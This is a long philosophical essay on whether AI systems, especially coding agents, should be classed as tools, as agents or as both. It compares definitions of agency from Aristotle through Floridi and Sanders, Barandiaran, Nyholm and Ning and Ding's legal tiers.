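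People expect a tool, such as a chisel, to stay where they leave it. Roman landowners could not assume this about slaves, their "speaking" equipment. Varro includes a rule from an earlier writer, Saserna, that nobody might leave the farm except the overseer, the butler and anyone the overseer sent on an errand. He also advises owners to ask good workers how to do a job, so that they feel less despised. Wagons need no such rules or advice. An AI agent with access to a company's files needs limits on where it may go, but a manager told only that the company has bought a new tool may not think to ask about them.

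Part of this loss predates AI, because mousetraps and thermostats also act unattended. Their owners can at least assume that each device will keep doing the same thing, but someone who hears an AI agent called a tool cannot assume this about the agent.

People also infer a user's intentions from a tool's effects. If there is a nail in the wall, somebody probably wanted it there. Fagan describes an AI agent that gets the instruction to plan a birthday party, then chooses a theme, draws up a guest list and shops for gifts. Suppose it leaves out the host's sister. If the host had written the list with a pen, the family could conclude that the host had left her out on purpose or forgotten her. With the agent, her absence may reveal nothing about what the host wanted. This is different from an ordinary accident with a tool, in which a person aims at the nail and hits the wall. The host may never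 have considered individual guests at all. (Who should answer for the omission is a separate question.)

Fagan's definition goes further, because it does not require a user. He points out that if the record of who owned the automatic newsletter disappeared, the software would still collect stories, send emails and take payments. It would remain an autonomous tool in his sense even though its owners no longer used it. His definition does not depend on the subscribers either, though they could be said to use it. This may suit an article about lost owners, but in the ordinary sense a tool serves somebody's end. Supporters who want to keep that inference should keep the user in the definition.

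The remaining inference is that people may wear out a tool, sell it or throw it away without asking what would be good for it. They oil a saw only so that it will cut well next time. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle applied much of this thinking to slaves. He called a slave "a living tool" and a tool "a lifeless slave", and held that a master could not be friends with a slave as a slave, though the master could be friends with him as a human being.

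Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, points out a major inconsistency in Aristotle's treatment of slavery. Aristotle's ethical works deny that master and slave share any common benefit, but his theory of natural slavery, as Ober and Tasioulas describe it, makes their interests coincide. The idea of a living tool makes this confusion easy, because a tool, unlike a human being, has no good of its own for anyone to share in. Varro likewise treated slaves as property to be protected, like a plough, when he advised owners to work unhealthy land with hired hands because this was more profitable than using their own slaves.

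The modern definition avoids Aristotle's mistake if people establish that a thing has no interests before they use it without regard to its own good. The danger is that they will call an AI system a tool because they use it as one, and conclude from the word that it has no interests.

### Would a category of autonomous tools keep the inferences?

Defenders of a wider definition can reply that people need not lose these inferences. Biologists class penguins as birds, and nobody who knows about penguins concludes that they fly. "Tool" could likewise be a genus that includes autonomous tools as a species. People would infer from "tool" that a thing serves someone's end and has no interests, from "hand tool" that it also stays put and that its effects are its user's doing, and from "autonomous tool" that somebody needs to set limits on it. Fagan begins such a scheme by calling algorithms and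 machines species of the genus "tool".

The genus-and-species scheme has an advantage over Dron's principle, under which a change of settings can move a product out of the category of tools. Under the scheme, the product stays a tool. If a customer switches off its requests for approval, it changes from a supervised tool to an autonomous one, and people can tell from the adjective what is different.

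Fagan's definition of the autonomous species doesn't preserve the inference about intentions, though. It covers systems that run without oversight, which include dishwashers as well as coding agents. His examples include software that trades a stock under conditions the trader has set, and he sometimes writes "automated" instead of "autonomous". A trader whose rule is to sell below ten dollars has decided on the sale in a way that the host did not decide about the sister. The autonomous species should therefore contain only systems that select their own steps. Dishwashers and simple trading rules would go into an automatic species, whose effects still reflect what somebody chose.

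This repair makes the scheme consistent, but people would have to keep using the adjective. Fagan tells his readers that he will sometimes use "algorithm", "tool" and "machine" interchangeably, and asks them to keep his three conditions in mind. Readers of a law article can probably manage that. But an employee who reads "the tool deleted three folders" in a log sees only the noun, and may assume that a colleague used the tool and start looking for that person. A passenger who orders a taxi without knowing that it drives itself will notice the empty front seat when it arrives, but the employee may see nothing that reveals the mistake.

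The genus may also be too broad. It would count roads and medicines as tools, because they have no interests and people use them to reach ends. It would also count the floor that Qin and colleagues found problematic. Supporters could add Dron's condition that a tool helps to change something other than itself. This would exclude the floor and keep the AI agent, but it would also exclude the stick the gorilla used to test depth, unless learning something counts as a change. Medicines would still qualify, because they change the patient.

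Widening "tool" also widens "use". A carpenter using a hammer chooses every blow, whereas the host using the party-planning agent states a goal and perhaps a budget. This sense of "use" would have been familiar to Aristotle, since masters used slaves largely by giving them orders. English speakers usually describe this relation with other verbs, such as "hire" for couriers, "command" for soldiers and "train" for dogs, and saying that someone "uses" people is normally a complaint. Supporters of widening "tool" would extend "use" to giving instructions to a machine that works out for itself how to follow them.

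## What separate category could AI belong to, and at what cost?

People who want to keep the ordinary meanings of "tool" and "use" can stop calling AI systems tools. They still have to say what AI is, because things as different as clouds, nurses and lawsuits are not tools either. In *AI is not a Tool* (2025), van Biezen calls AI an "emerging actor" because people increasingly hand over decisions they used to make themselves, and Harari argues similarly. But leaving a decision to something is not enough to make it an actor, since people also leave decisions to a tossed coin.

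Most supporters of a separate category call its members agents, but that word also needs defining conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out that, in a very broad sense, things act on each other whenever one causes a change in another. Acid acts on metal in this sense and a hammer acts on a nail, so the category would include every tool. Narrower definitions differ on where agency begins. Four cases help to compare them: a thermostat, a chess program, a chatbot, and a coding agent that works for hours on a single request.

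### The standard theory: acting on intentions

Since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, philosophers have mostly explained action in terms of intention. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, a being acts intentionally when mental states that make sense of its movement, such as a desire and a belief, cause that movement in the right way. A being can also act unintentionally, but only by doing something intentional. For example, if you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still your action because you meant to turn on the light.

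The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. He wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the movement, but he does not let go on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases.

Under this theory, whether an AI system qualifies depends on whether it has mental states, and there are two ways to decide that. Realists require internal states that really represent a goal and a way to reach it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it far from obvious that artificial systems have them. On Dennett's approach, it is enough that attributing mental states to a system predicts its behavior well, so a chess program and a coding agent qualify easily. A thermostat might too, since supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts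 its behavior fairly well. The theory may therefore exclude every present AI system or include nearly all of them, depending on which approach is right, and philosophers of mind have not settled that.

Davidson also thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would exclude dogs. Chatbots produce fluent text, but whether that amounts to the competence he had in mind is part of the same unsettled question.

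Some accounts require more than intentions. Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them, and Margaryan's condition of self-reflexivity is similar. But Frankfurt's condition is for being a person, so a system could fail it and still be an agent.

The standard theory has also seemed too demanding for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers have taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of action. A bacterium that swims towards food seems to be doing something, though few people would say it has beliefs.

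### Minimal agency: acting for one's own sake

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), wanted a definition that would include bacteria but not everything. They started from definitions in AI and robotics, such as the one in Russell and Norvig's textbook, where an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They objected that such definitions leave "perceiving" and "acting" unexplained. A thermostat meets the textbook's definition. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), give it as the usual example of a "simple reflex agent", the most basic of their five classes.

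Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions instead:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates what it does by a norm of its own, so it can fail by that norm. Planets cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

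Each condition excludes some cases. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors are not governed by any of the person's norms and are not actions. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. The bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

Asymmetry was the hardest to define. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor will statistics about what influences what always reveal the agent, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it follow nearly the same path. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore looked at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

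dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical. In the last equation, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions, p, during some period T. The diver's muscles turn standing on rock into free fall, and gravity then causes most of the motion. The definition is still somewhat loose because the modeler often has to choose what to treat as a condition and what as part of the state.

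A thermostat might pass this part, since it changes the conditions in a room when it switches on the boiler. It fails on individuality, because a factory put its parts together, and on normativity, because the owner chose the temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues argue more generally that a system should not serve as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, for example by optimising a function that somebody else fixed. This excludes the chess program. It also seems to exclude the chatbot and the coding agent, since training and users' requests supply their standards, and their software continues to exist whether or not the tests pass.

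The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same conclusion about artificial systems, but treats metabolism as a requirement for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues disagree. They think being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, and that a self-sustaining pattern of habits might also qualify. If Fagan's automatic newsletter rented its own server with subscription money and dropped unpopular topics when money ran short, its activity would help keep it going, as swimming helps keep a bacterium going. But if the money ran out, the software could sit on a disk for years and start again, whereas a bacterium's parts decay once it stops working. Their definition requires processes that would run down without one another, so the newsletter probably falls short, though it comes closer than a far more capable coding agent. The definition therefore gives no reason to think that AI will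 become an agent simply by getting better at its work.

### Artificial agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set aside both minds and self-maintenance. In their account an agent has three features:

1. Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
2. Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

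A simple thermostat is interactive. With a timer, it also changes state when nothing around it has changed, but it always follows the same rules and so is not an agent. A thermostat that learns when the household gets up changes its rules, so it apparently has all three features. A chess program also qualifies if it learns from its games. A chatbot's claim to be an agent is doubtful, and may be weaker than the learning thermostat's, because it waits for a prompt and its model stays the same between updates, though it may adapt within a conversation. The coding agent has a better claim than the chatbot because it carries on without new prompts and may record what it learns.

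These verdicts also depend on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. Suppose a chess program stops playing an opening after losing with it. An opponent who sees only the moves would conclude that the program has changed its rules and is therefore adaptable. A programmer who can read the learning procedure would conclude that it is not adaptable, because one fixed rule produced both the old moves and the new ones. Two people can therefore reach opposite answers without either making a mistake, so someone who writes a contract or a regulation would have to specify the level as well as the definition.

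Floridi and Sanders wanted to say that a system can be the source of good or evil without having free will, mental states or responsibility. They acknowledge that the main "cost" is a larger class of agents, and of moral agents. In a 2023 article that Striano discusses in *Can artificial agents act?*, Floridi described AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can succeed at a task without understanding it. Striano observes that whether solving problems counts as intelligence depends on how one defines intelligence. Floridi's slogan is therefore easier to accept if "intelligence" means understanding, but it adds no condition that would exclude the learning thermostat from the class of agents.

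Parts of an animal may also count as agents under these criteria. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet them, and that existing AI systems are not agents in the way human beings and other organisms are. A similar doubt arises about cells. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s in which an immune cell chases a bacterium between red blood cells and swallows it. Even if tentacles and immune cells are agents inside larger agents, a category that includes them is a poor guide to which machines have stopped being tools.

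### Profiles instead of a line

Some writers grade systems on several scales instead of drawing a single line between agents and everything else. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each AI agent a profile made up of its autonomy, its efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality. A thermostat, for example, runs unattended and affects a real room, but it has one simple goal. A chess program can beat any human but has almost no generality or effect outside the game. A chatbot is general but takes little action by itself, while a coding agent has more autonomy and efficacy. A yes or no answer to "is it an agent?" would hide these differences.

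In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) offer a longer scheme with eight dimensions, each with levels rising from non-agentic. They contrast an analytical program, which works only when a person starts it, with GitHub Copilot, which watches a programmer's work and suggests or changes code. They prefer "agentic" to "agent" because people have long used "agent" loosely for chatbots and other software that resembles a person in some way.

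Their scheme has four conditions. Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability come from the 2004 account, and normativity comes from *Defining Agency*. They judge that systems built on large models meet all four more fully than earlier AI did. However, they take normativity to mean that goals guide the system, even if users set those goals. Barandiaran and colleagues introduced the condition to exclude such goals. Readers told that AI meets the conditions for minimal agency therefore need to check which version of normativity is meant.

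A profile also doesn't settle whether AI is a tool. If agency comes in degrees, people who say that some systems are not tools must still decide how much agency a system needs before it stops being one.

### Ning and Ding's three tiers

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, do choose. They object that law offers only "tool" and "person", and they sort autonomous systems into three tiers by how deeply each one is integrated into four dimensions:

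- Cyber: how far it processes information, keeps a memory and decides without a person's oversight.
- Physical: how far it senses, moves through and handles the material world.
- Social: how far it takes part in human relationships and institutions.
- Thinking: how complex its goals are, how far ahead it plans and how well it adapts.

An assessor scores each dimension as minimal, moderate or deep. A system with at least moderate Social integration becomes a candidate for the middle tier whatever its other scores. The assessor then matches the whole pattern of scores to a tier, and a review panel decides cases near a boundary.

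| Tier | Pattern of scores | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Confined Actor | One or two dimensions moderate or deep, Social minimal | Industrial robot arm, recommendation algorithm, diagnostic AI |
| Socially-Aware Interactor | Three or more dimensions, with Social at least moderate | Companion robot, AI tutor, autonomous customer agent |
| CPST-Integrated Agent | All four dimensions deep, with long-term goals of its own | Future artificial general intelligence, autonomous city infrastructure |

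Different rules would apply to each tier, from stricter product liability at the bottom to a qualified legal personhood at the top.

A thermostat would score minimal almost everywhere and fall below the lowest tier. A chess program is a Confined Actor. A chatbot may start as one and move up as its users come to depend on it, which is Ning and Ding's example of a system that changes tier. The coding agent may score deep on Cyber and at least moderate on Thinking, but it has no body and little social interaction. Ning and Ding write that a system of this type can remain a Confined Actor, a tier they describe as "advanced tools". Such systems are the hardest to call tools, because they choose their own steps for hours. They can therefore stay in the tier for tools despite this autonomy, while a much simpler companion robot leaves it.

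That result makes sense because the scheme is meant to protect people who become attached to machines, and people don't grieve when a company replaces its coding agent. But Harari and Margaryan disagree about a different question.

The tiers also leave gaps. A driverless lorry that plans its own route could score moderate or deep on Cyber, Physical and Thinking, and minimal on Social. It would then have one dimension too many for a Confined Actor but lack the social role of an Interactor. A robotic pet with deep Social integration and minimal scores elsewhere is a candidate for the middle tier under the scoring steps but does not match that tier's pattern. An intelligent system with no body could never reach the top tier. Ning and Ding admit that nobody has validated the combined scores, that the boundary between the lower tiers needs to be more precise, and that systems that rarely deal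 with people, such as trading software, may need different definitions.

### Where each boundary falls

The table collects the verdicts. Most come from applying the definitions' conditions, and several are debatable.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chess program | Chatbot | Coding agent | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that senses and acts | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | A link from input to output |
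| Standard theory, realist version | No | Doubtful | Unsettled | Unsettled | Real mental states |
| Standard theory, Dennett's version | Perhaps | Agent | Agent | Agent | Whether beliefs and desires predict it |
| Minimal agency | No | No | No | No | A norm of the system's own |
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | If it learns | If it learns | Doubtful | Probably | Whether its rules change, at a chosen level |
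| Graded profiles | Lowest | Low | Middling | Highest | No boundary |
| Three tiers | Below the scheme | Confined Actor | Either lower tier | Confined Actor | Mostly its social role |

No row clearly separates the coding agent from the thermostat and the chess program in the way supporters of a separate category seem to want. The criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability come closest, but a learning thermostat also meets them. One could add conditions until only the right systems were left, such as requiring an agent to choose among many kinds of action over many steps. That might usefully define an AI agent, but it would not explain why something that meets the definition stops being a tool.

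The verdicts also differ too much across the columns to move "AI" as a whole into a new category. A program that ranks search results or reads X-rays has little in common with a system that writes and runs its own code. Supporters can limit the claim to AI agents, as most of them probably intend, but the limit is hard to apply. A model's autonomy varies with its settings, so the category would have to apply to a model in a particular set-up rather than to the product people buy.

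### Changing the concept of an agent

A separate category has the apparent advantage of keeping the old meaning of "tool", but it changes the meaning of "agent" instead. The realist version of the standard theory requires agents to have intentions, and under it nobody can yet say that a coding agent qualifies. To include coding agents with confidence, supporters of a separate category have to drop that requirement. Strawson's complaint about changing the subject then applies to them as much as to anyone who widens "tool".

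Widening the concept of an agent is a smaller change than it looks, because much of it happened before present AI systems existed. Adewumi and colleagues trace the word "agent" to a Latin term for someone or something that produces an effect. Computer scientists were already writing definitions of it for software and robots in the 1990s, and philosophers had begun to widen the concept to include simple organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests keeping the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency, intentional agency, while allowing more basic kinds as well.

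Taking AI out of the category of tools requires showing both that AI is an agent and that agents are not tools. A demanding definition of an agent makes the second claim plausible, since the clearest agents are people, but the evidence that AI meets that definition is missing. AI easily meets a looser definition, but so does a learning thermostat, which people have no reason to stop calling a tool. The case for a separate category needs a definition on which both claims hold, and none of the definitions above clearly provides one.

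### What people infer from "agent"

If "the agent" replaced "the tool" in the log entry about the deleted folders, the employee might not wrongly assume that a person chose to delete them, and so might not go looking for a colleague. But they might make other false assumptions, such as that the system had a reason for deleting the folders, and not ask who gave it access.

People commonly conclude that an agent has beliefs and intentions, that things can go well or badly for it, and that it may deserve blame. Definitions of agency differ in which of these conclusions they support. The standard theory supports the first, because it requires an agent to have beliefs and intentions. Minimal agency supports the second. Barandiaran and colleagues recommend that a model of an agent should "benefit" or "suffer" from what it does in a way that affects whether it can continue. Floridi and Sanders offer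 criteria that support none of the three, and they deliberately separate being a moral agent from being responsible.

A company that calls its product an agent because it meets a loose definition may lead customers to conclusions that only a strict definition would justify and that nobody has shown to be true. Widening "tool" has the opposite problem, because people lose inferences they had relied on.

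The wider definition of a tool, as something without interests of its own, may rule out minimal agents. Anything that meets the normativity condition has a good of its own, at least in the thin sense that some conditions help it to survive. If that counts as having interests, nothing could be both a minimal agent and a tool. Supporters of a separate category wanted such a division, but this one would class present AI systems as tools and bacteria as agents.

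### Biology and law already use grades

One natural reply to the boundary problem is that people already manage well with categories that come in degrees. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from the self-maintaining organisation of protocells, which are simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy. Nobody needs to find the exact point at which a growing organism or an evolving lineage became an agent. Similarly, a hard case in the middle of the scale, such as the learning thermostat, doesn't show that a coding agent is just like a hammer.

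A graded scale answers anyone who demands a perfectly sharp line, but it is less helpful to people who need to know what the scale measures. In biology, the steps all concern how a system keeps itself going, yet the John Templeton Foundation reports that the field has no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises. The AI schemes measure different things. A system can rank higher on one because it plans further ahead and higher on another because a lonely person talks to it every evening. Biologists can also leave the question open for decades because little in their daily work depends on it, whereas a firm must decide this week whether software may send payments without approval.

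Law is a better model in that respect, because legislators attach duties to grades before anyone has settled the theory. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, and engineers and regulators use a standard scale of driving automation. These examples show that graded rules are practical. But a system can move up a scale of risk or automation without changing category, just as a car that needs no driver is still a car. Rules for AI could therefore be graded while all of it is still called a tool. Ning and Ding see this limit when they criticise the AI Act for classifying systems by what they do and not by what they are. If they are right that rules need a theory of what a system is, the success of risk levels does little to support their own tiers.

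Grades also go out of date. Adewumi and colleagues use a scale from 1990 with three levels. A level 1 system achieves set objectives, a level 2 system adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. A learning thermostat and a coding agent both seem to belong at level 2, so the scale no longer separates systems that differ in important ways. There may be no clear examples of level 3. Adewumi and colleagues cite reports of AI models modifying goals that people gave them, but a system that departs from an assigned goal has not necessarily developed one of its own.

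Wissuchek and Zschech try to allow for future systems by building a typology, which can include types that do not exist yet, rather than a taxonomy of existing systems. Their typology can fit systems that rank higher on its existing scales, but not systems that would need a new scale. Ning and Ding would reassess each system after a major update, after a period such as 12 months, or when users report that their relationship with it has changed. This keeps a system's tier up to date as long as the tiers themselves stay useful. If they don't, the rules have to change, and Ning and Ding warn that this happens slowly. The "common carrier" category, which lawyers developed for railways and telegraphs, still shapes telecommunications regulation. Manufacturers also cannot easily plan for duties that may change each time the categories are revised.

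### Could a new term avoid the old associations?

One could coin a word instead of stretching "agent", and state exactly what follows from it. Scientists often do this, and readers don't expect a quark's "colour" to be visible. Engineers can likewise define "AI agent" as a program that takes several actions towards a goal, and ignore what philosophers require of an agent. This works well within a technical document because readers have the definition in front of them.

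A new term works less well when it contains an old word. "Agentic" avoids calling the system an agent, but people who hear that software has agency will naturally assume it is an agent. "Actor" and "Interactor" are no more neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the philosopher Sims traces the concept of an agent to a basic mechanism for reading minds, which disposes people to treat agents as a distinct kind of thing. If Sims is right, defining the term at the start of a text will not remove that disposition, though this is a philosophical theory of the concept and not a test of labels.

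A word with no history, such as an arbitrary string of letters, would avoid all of this, but people wouldn't understand it until they had learned the rules for it. Dron's "metatool" is a compromise. Anyone can guess that it has something to do with tools and their use, but it keeps AI closer to the category of tools, which supporters of a separate category want AI to leave.

Brain death is an encouraging precedent, and the term succeeded even though it was not neutral. Doctors kept the word "death" because they wanted some of its consequences to carry over, including permission to switch off the ventilator, and the term came with rules about the patients. A term for AI systems could keep one inference from "agent", that the system selected the step, and one from "tool", that a person is still answerable for setting it to work. Whoever introduced the term would have to write down both inferences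 and specify which conclusions about beliefs and interests do not follow. Without those rules, users would have to guess which associations still apply.

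## Can one system be both a tool and an agent?

People who want to widen the concept of a tool and people who want to put AI in a separate category both assume that nothing can be a tool and an agent at once in the ordinary sense of those words. If that assumption is false, the concepts need less revision than either side thinks.

"Tool" and "agent" may describe different things about a system, in which case one system could be both. A person can be both a passenger and a mammal, because "passenger" describes their relation to a train and "mammal" describes what kind of animal they are.

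### Role concepts and kind concepts

A role concept applies to a thing because of how someone uses it or how it relates to other things. A kind concept applies because of what the thing is. People who build ontologies, the formal schemes that computers use to classify data, have made this distinction more exact. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* defines a role by two features:

- It is anti-rigid, which means that whatever has it could lose it and still exist. A student can leave university, but a person cannot stop being a person and carry on.
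- It is notionally dependent, which means that it applies to one thing only if a related concept applies to another. For example, nobody is a student unless somebody is a teacher.

"Tool" seems to have both features, since a stone can stop being a tool and a tool in use has a user. The distinction matters because kinds exclude one another in a way that roles do not. In *gUFO* (2026), one of these schemes, no object can belong to more than one basic kind, so a database that lists something as both a person and a dog contains a mistake. The database can still list a person as a student, because student is a role.

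*DOLCE* (2023) describes another scheme, using the example of a school class that has one teacher before the break, none during it and a different one afterwards. The scheme classifies persons as "agentive" objects and the role of teacher as non-agentive. An agent can therefore fill a role that is not itself an agent.

The argument that a tool can be an agent goes as follows:

1. A stone in a field is not a tool. It becomes one when a camper uses it to drive in a tent peg, and stops being one when the camper throws it away, though the stone has hardly changed.
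2. Whether something is a tool therefore depends on how somebody uses it, so "tool" is a role concept.
3. Whether something is an agent depends on what it can do, such as pursue a goal and adjust to circumstances, so "agent" is a kind concept.
4. Filling a role does not usually settle what kind of thing something is.
5. A thing can therefore be both a tool and an agent, unless something about the role of a tool excludes agents.

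The exception in the last step is important because some roles are open only to certain kinds of things. In *gUFO*, for instance, only a person can be a student. Harari could accept the first four steps and reply that only things that do not act can fill the role of a tool. The argument removes the impression that "tool" and "agent" are rival answers to one question, but it doesn't prove that one system can be both.

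One could also question whether "agent" names a kind. *An ontological approach to the construction of problem-solving models* lists it as a role, together with "patient", the thing acted on. A barber is the agent when he cuts a customer's hair and the patient when someone cuts his. This barely weakens the argument, because one thing can have two roles in different relations. A programmer may use a coding agent to repair some software, and the coding agent may also select the repair.

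### Tools that nobody is using

An obvious objection is that an unused hammer is still a tool. Arp and Smith, in *Function, role and disposition in Basic Formal Ontology*, would say that the hammer has a function, whereas a stone that marks a boundary has only a role. The stone has its role because of its circumstances. According to *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024), a thing can gain or lose a role without any change to its physical structure. The hammer has its function because someone designed its physical structure for driving nails.

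"Tool" is therefore not purely a role concept. A thing can be a tool by use, by design, or both. In *The interconnection between artifacts and realizable entities*, Toyoshima, Barton and colleagues describe a clay pot made to hold liquid and later used to hold a door. They call something a "usefact" when people intend to use it for a purpose other than its original one. The pot becomes a usefact when it is used to hold the door, but it is still an artefact, whereas a pebble used as a paperweight is only a usefact.

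The boundary between use and design is also gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* notes that a stone used as a hammer soon becomes spherical, and that even the first blow breaks off fragments. It also describes a classification by the philosopher Randall Dipert, who calls an unmodified stone an "instrument" and keeps "tool" for things people have deliberately altered. In Dipert's terms, the first step of the argument is false.

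A weaker version of the argument avoids these objections. As on the function account, "tool" describes what a thing is for, while "agent" describes what it can do. Engineers can build something for a purpose and also enable it to choose its own steps. A coding agent, then, is a tool by design and remains one overnight while nobody is using it. It has a better claim to be a tool than a worker bee does. Arp and Smith hold that bees have roles in the hive but not functions, because workers can become soldiers if something attacks the hive.

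### What employees and Kant show

Employees serve other people's goals but are still agents. A restaurant owner uses a waiter to bring food to customers, but the waiter decides which table to visit first. Holtgrave accepts that a labourer may be both an agent and a tool.

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity tells people to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The rule does not forbid using people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* observes that customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips, and usually nobody does anything wrong.

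According to one account in that article, using a person requires doing something to them for the sake of an end and intending their presence or participation to help bring that end about. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to stop a child from falling off a balcony has not used the spectator, who was only in the way. But a tourist who asks someone for directions does use that person, or more exactly their knowledge, and depends on their ability to act.

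Philosophers disagree about what "merely" adds. Kant's example is a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan, and he wrote that the lender could not possibly agree to this treatment. Christine Korsgaard takes him to mean that the borrower prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to the borrower's end. But her reading also seems to condemn lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. Whichever account is right, the moral question is how someone may use an agent, and the lender and the stranger are still agents even though someone used them.

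We therefore cannot infer from people's use of AI systems that these systems are not agents. But this doesn't show that they are agents. It also doesn't show that anything is both a tool and an agent, because people can use a courier's services without the courier being a tool.

We may refuse to call the courier a tool because couriers act, in which case agents cannot be tools and the assumption behind both options is correct. But if we refuse because couriers have interests and goals of their own, an agent without interests could be a tool. Ordinary usage gives little guidance on which reason is right, because the clearest examples of agents are people and animals, which also have interests. An AI agent may act without having interests, and until recently people had little reason to decide what to call such a thing.

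The reason based on interests seems more convincing. People who complain that their manager treats them as a tool usually mean that the manager ignores what they want, not that the manager has failed to notice that they act. Likewise, Aristotle's description of a slave as "a living tool" is offensive because it denies that the slave's own good matters.

Kant's rule protects persons, so it doesn't settle whether anyone could wrong an AI system by using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the rule should also cover animals such as chimpanzees and dolphins. Someone who wanted to extend the rule to AI would first have to show that the system has whatever earns persons this protection.

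### Agents under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that some machines are agents but do not act independently of people. He distinguishes several forms of agency, each of which a machine may have only within a limited domain:

- Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has it.
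- Principled agency is pursuing a goal while following rules, as a football player does.
- Supervised and deferential agency also requires an authority who can stop the agent or take over, such as a referee.
- Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism of one's actions, and to defend or change them in response.

An automated car navigates towards its destination and follows traffic rules, and people can take control of it or change its software. It therefore has supervised agency, but it lacks responsible agency because it cannot discuss the reasons for what it did.

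Nyholm then asks who started the activity. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually, because the child decided to play. A child who rakes leaves because a parent said to, and whose work the parent checks, is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does nearly all the raking. The car is like the child raking leaves, because a passenger chooses the destination and other people set the safety rules.

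Nyholm and Margaryan both challenge the claim that some AI systems act on their own. Margaryan denies that machines are agents, whereas Nyholm accepts that they act but denies that they act independently. The original contradiction remains, however, if choosing when to brake is enough for a car to act on its own.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that such machines have supervised agency but denies that people collaborate with them. When two people go for a walk together, each intends that *they* go for a walk, unlike two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Similarly, a passenger can intend to use a car to get home, and the car can have the goal of reaching that address, without either intending that they drive there together.

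Köhler therefore thinks people use these machines as instruments even though the machines are agents. He compares them with working animals. People use horses for travel, dogs to find drugs and cats to control pests, and the animals remain agents. They are better evidence against the assumption than the stone is, because they act while people use them.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Köhler counts something as an agent if it has states that represent its surroundings, states that set a goal, and the ability to intervene when they don't match. AlphaGoZero, a program that plays the board game Go, easily meets this definition, but someone who thinks agency requires real intentions can deny that it is an agent. Second, "instrument" may be a broader word than "tool". People readily say that a farmer uses a horse but hesitate to call the horse a tool, just as Dron hesitates to call sheepdogs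 tools.

Whether a tool can also be an agent depends on how both terms are defined. If a tool is anything made or used for a purpose, it can be an agent in any sense. If a tool must have no interests, it can still be an agent in Köhler's sense, though probably not a minimal agent like a bacterium. If a tool must leave the choice of steps to its user, a coding agent is not a tool under any definition of "agent". The assumption behind both options is correct only on this last view of tools, and anyone who holds that view must also deny that a satellite navigation system is a tool when it picks the route.

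### One model in different products

Supervised agency, as Nyholm describes it, depends partly on the arrangements around a machine, because people must be able to stop or update it. He says his analysis doesn't cover systems that have escaped human control. The arrangements around a language model matter even more, since a developer can put the same model into very different products.

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In an autocomplete product, the surrounding software displays the continuation as a suggestion, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. In an AI agent, the software treats some continuations as commands. It runs each command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the output marks the task as finished. A company could sell both products using the same model.

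If one system can be both a tool and an agent, it makes little sense to ask which of the two the model itself is. The classification applies to a deployment, which includes the model, the software around it, its permissions and its instructions. The levels of autonomy that engineers describe also apply to deployments.

This seems to undermine the claim that "agent" is a kind concept. If a model can become an agent without changing internally, as a person can become a passenger, agency looks like a role. One answer is that the agent is the whole system rather than the model. A car and a water pump may contain the same type of engine, but only the car is a vehicle, and it is a vehicle because of how it is built. Likewise, the autocomplete product and the coding agent are different systems that contain the same model.

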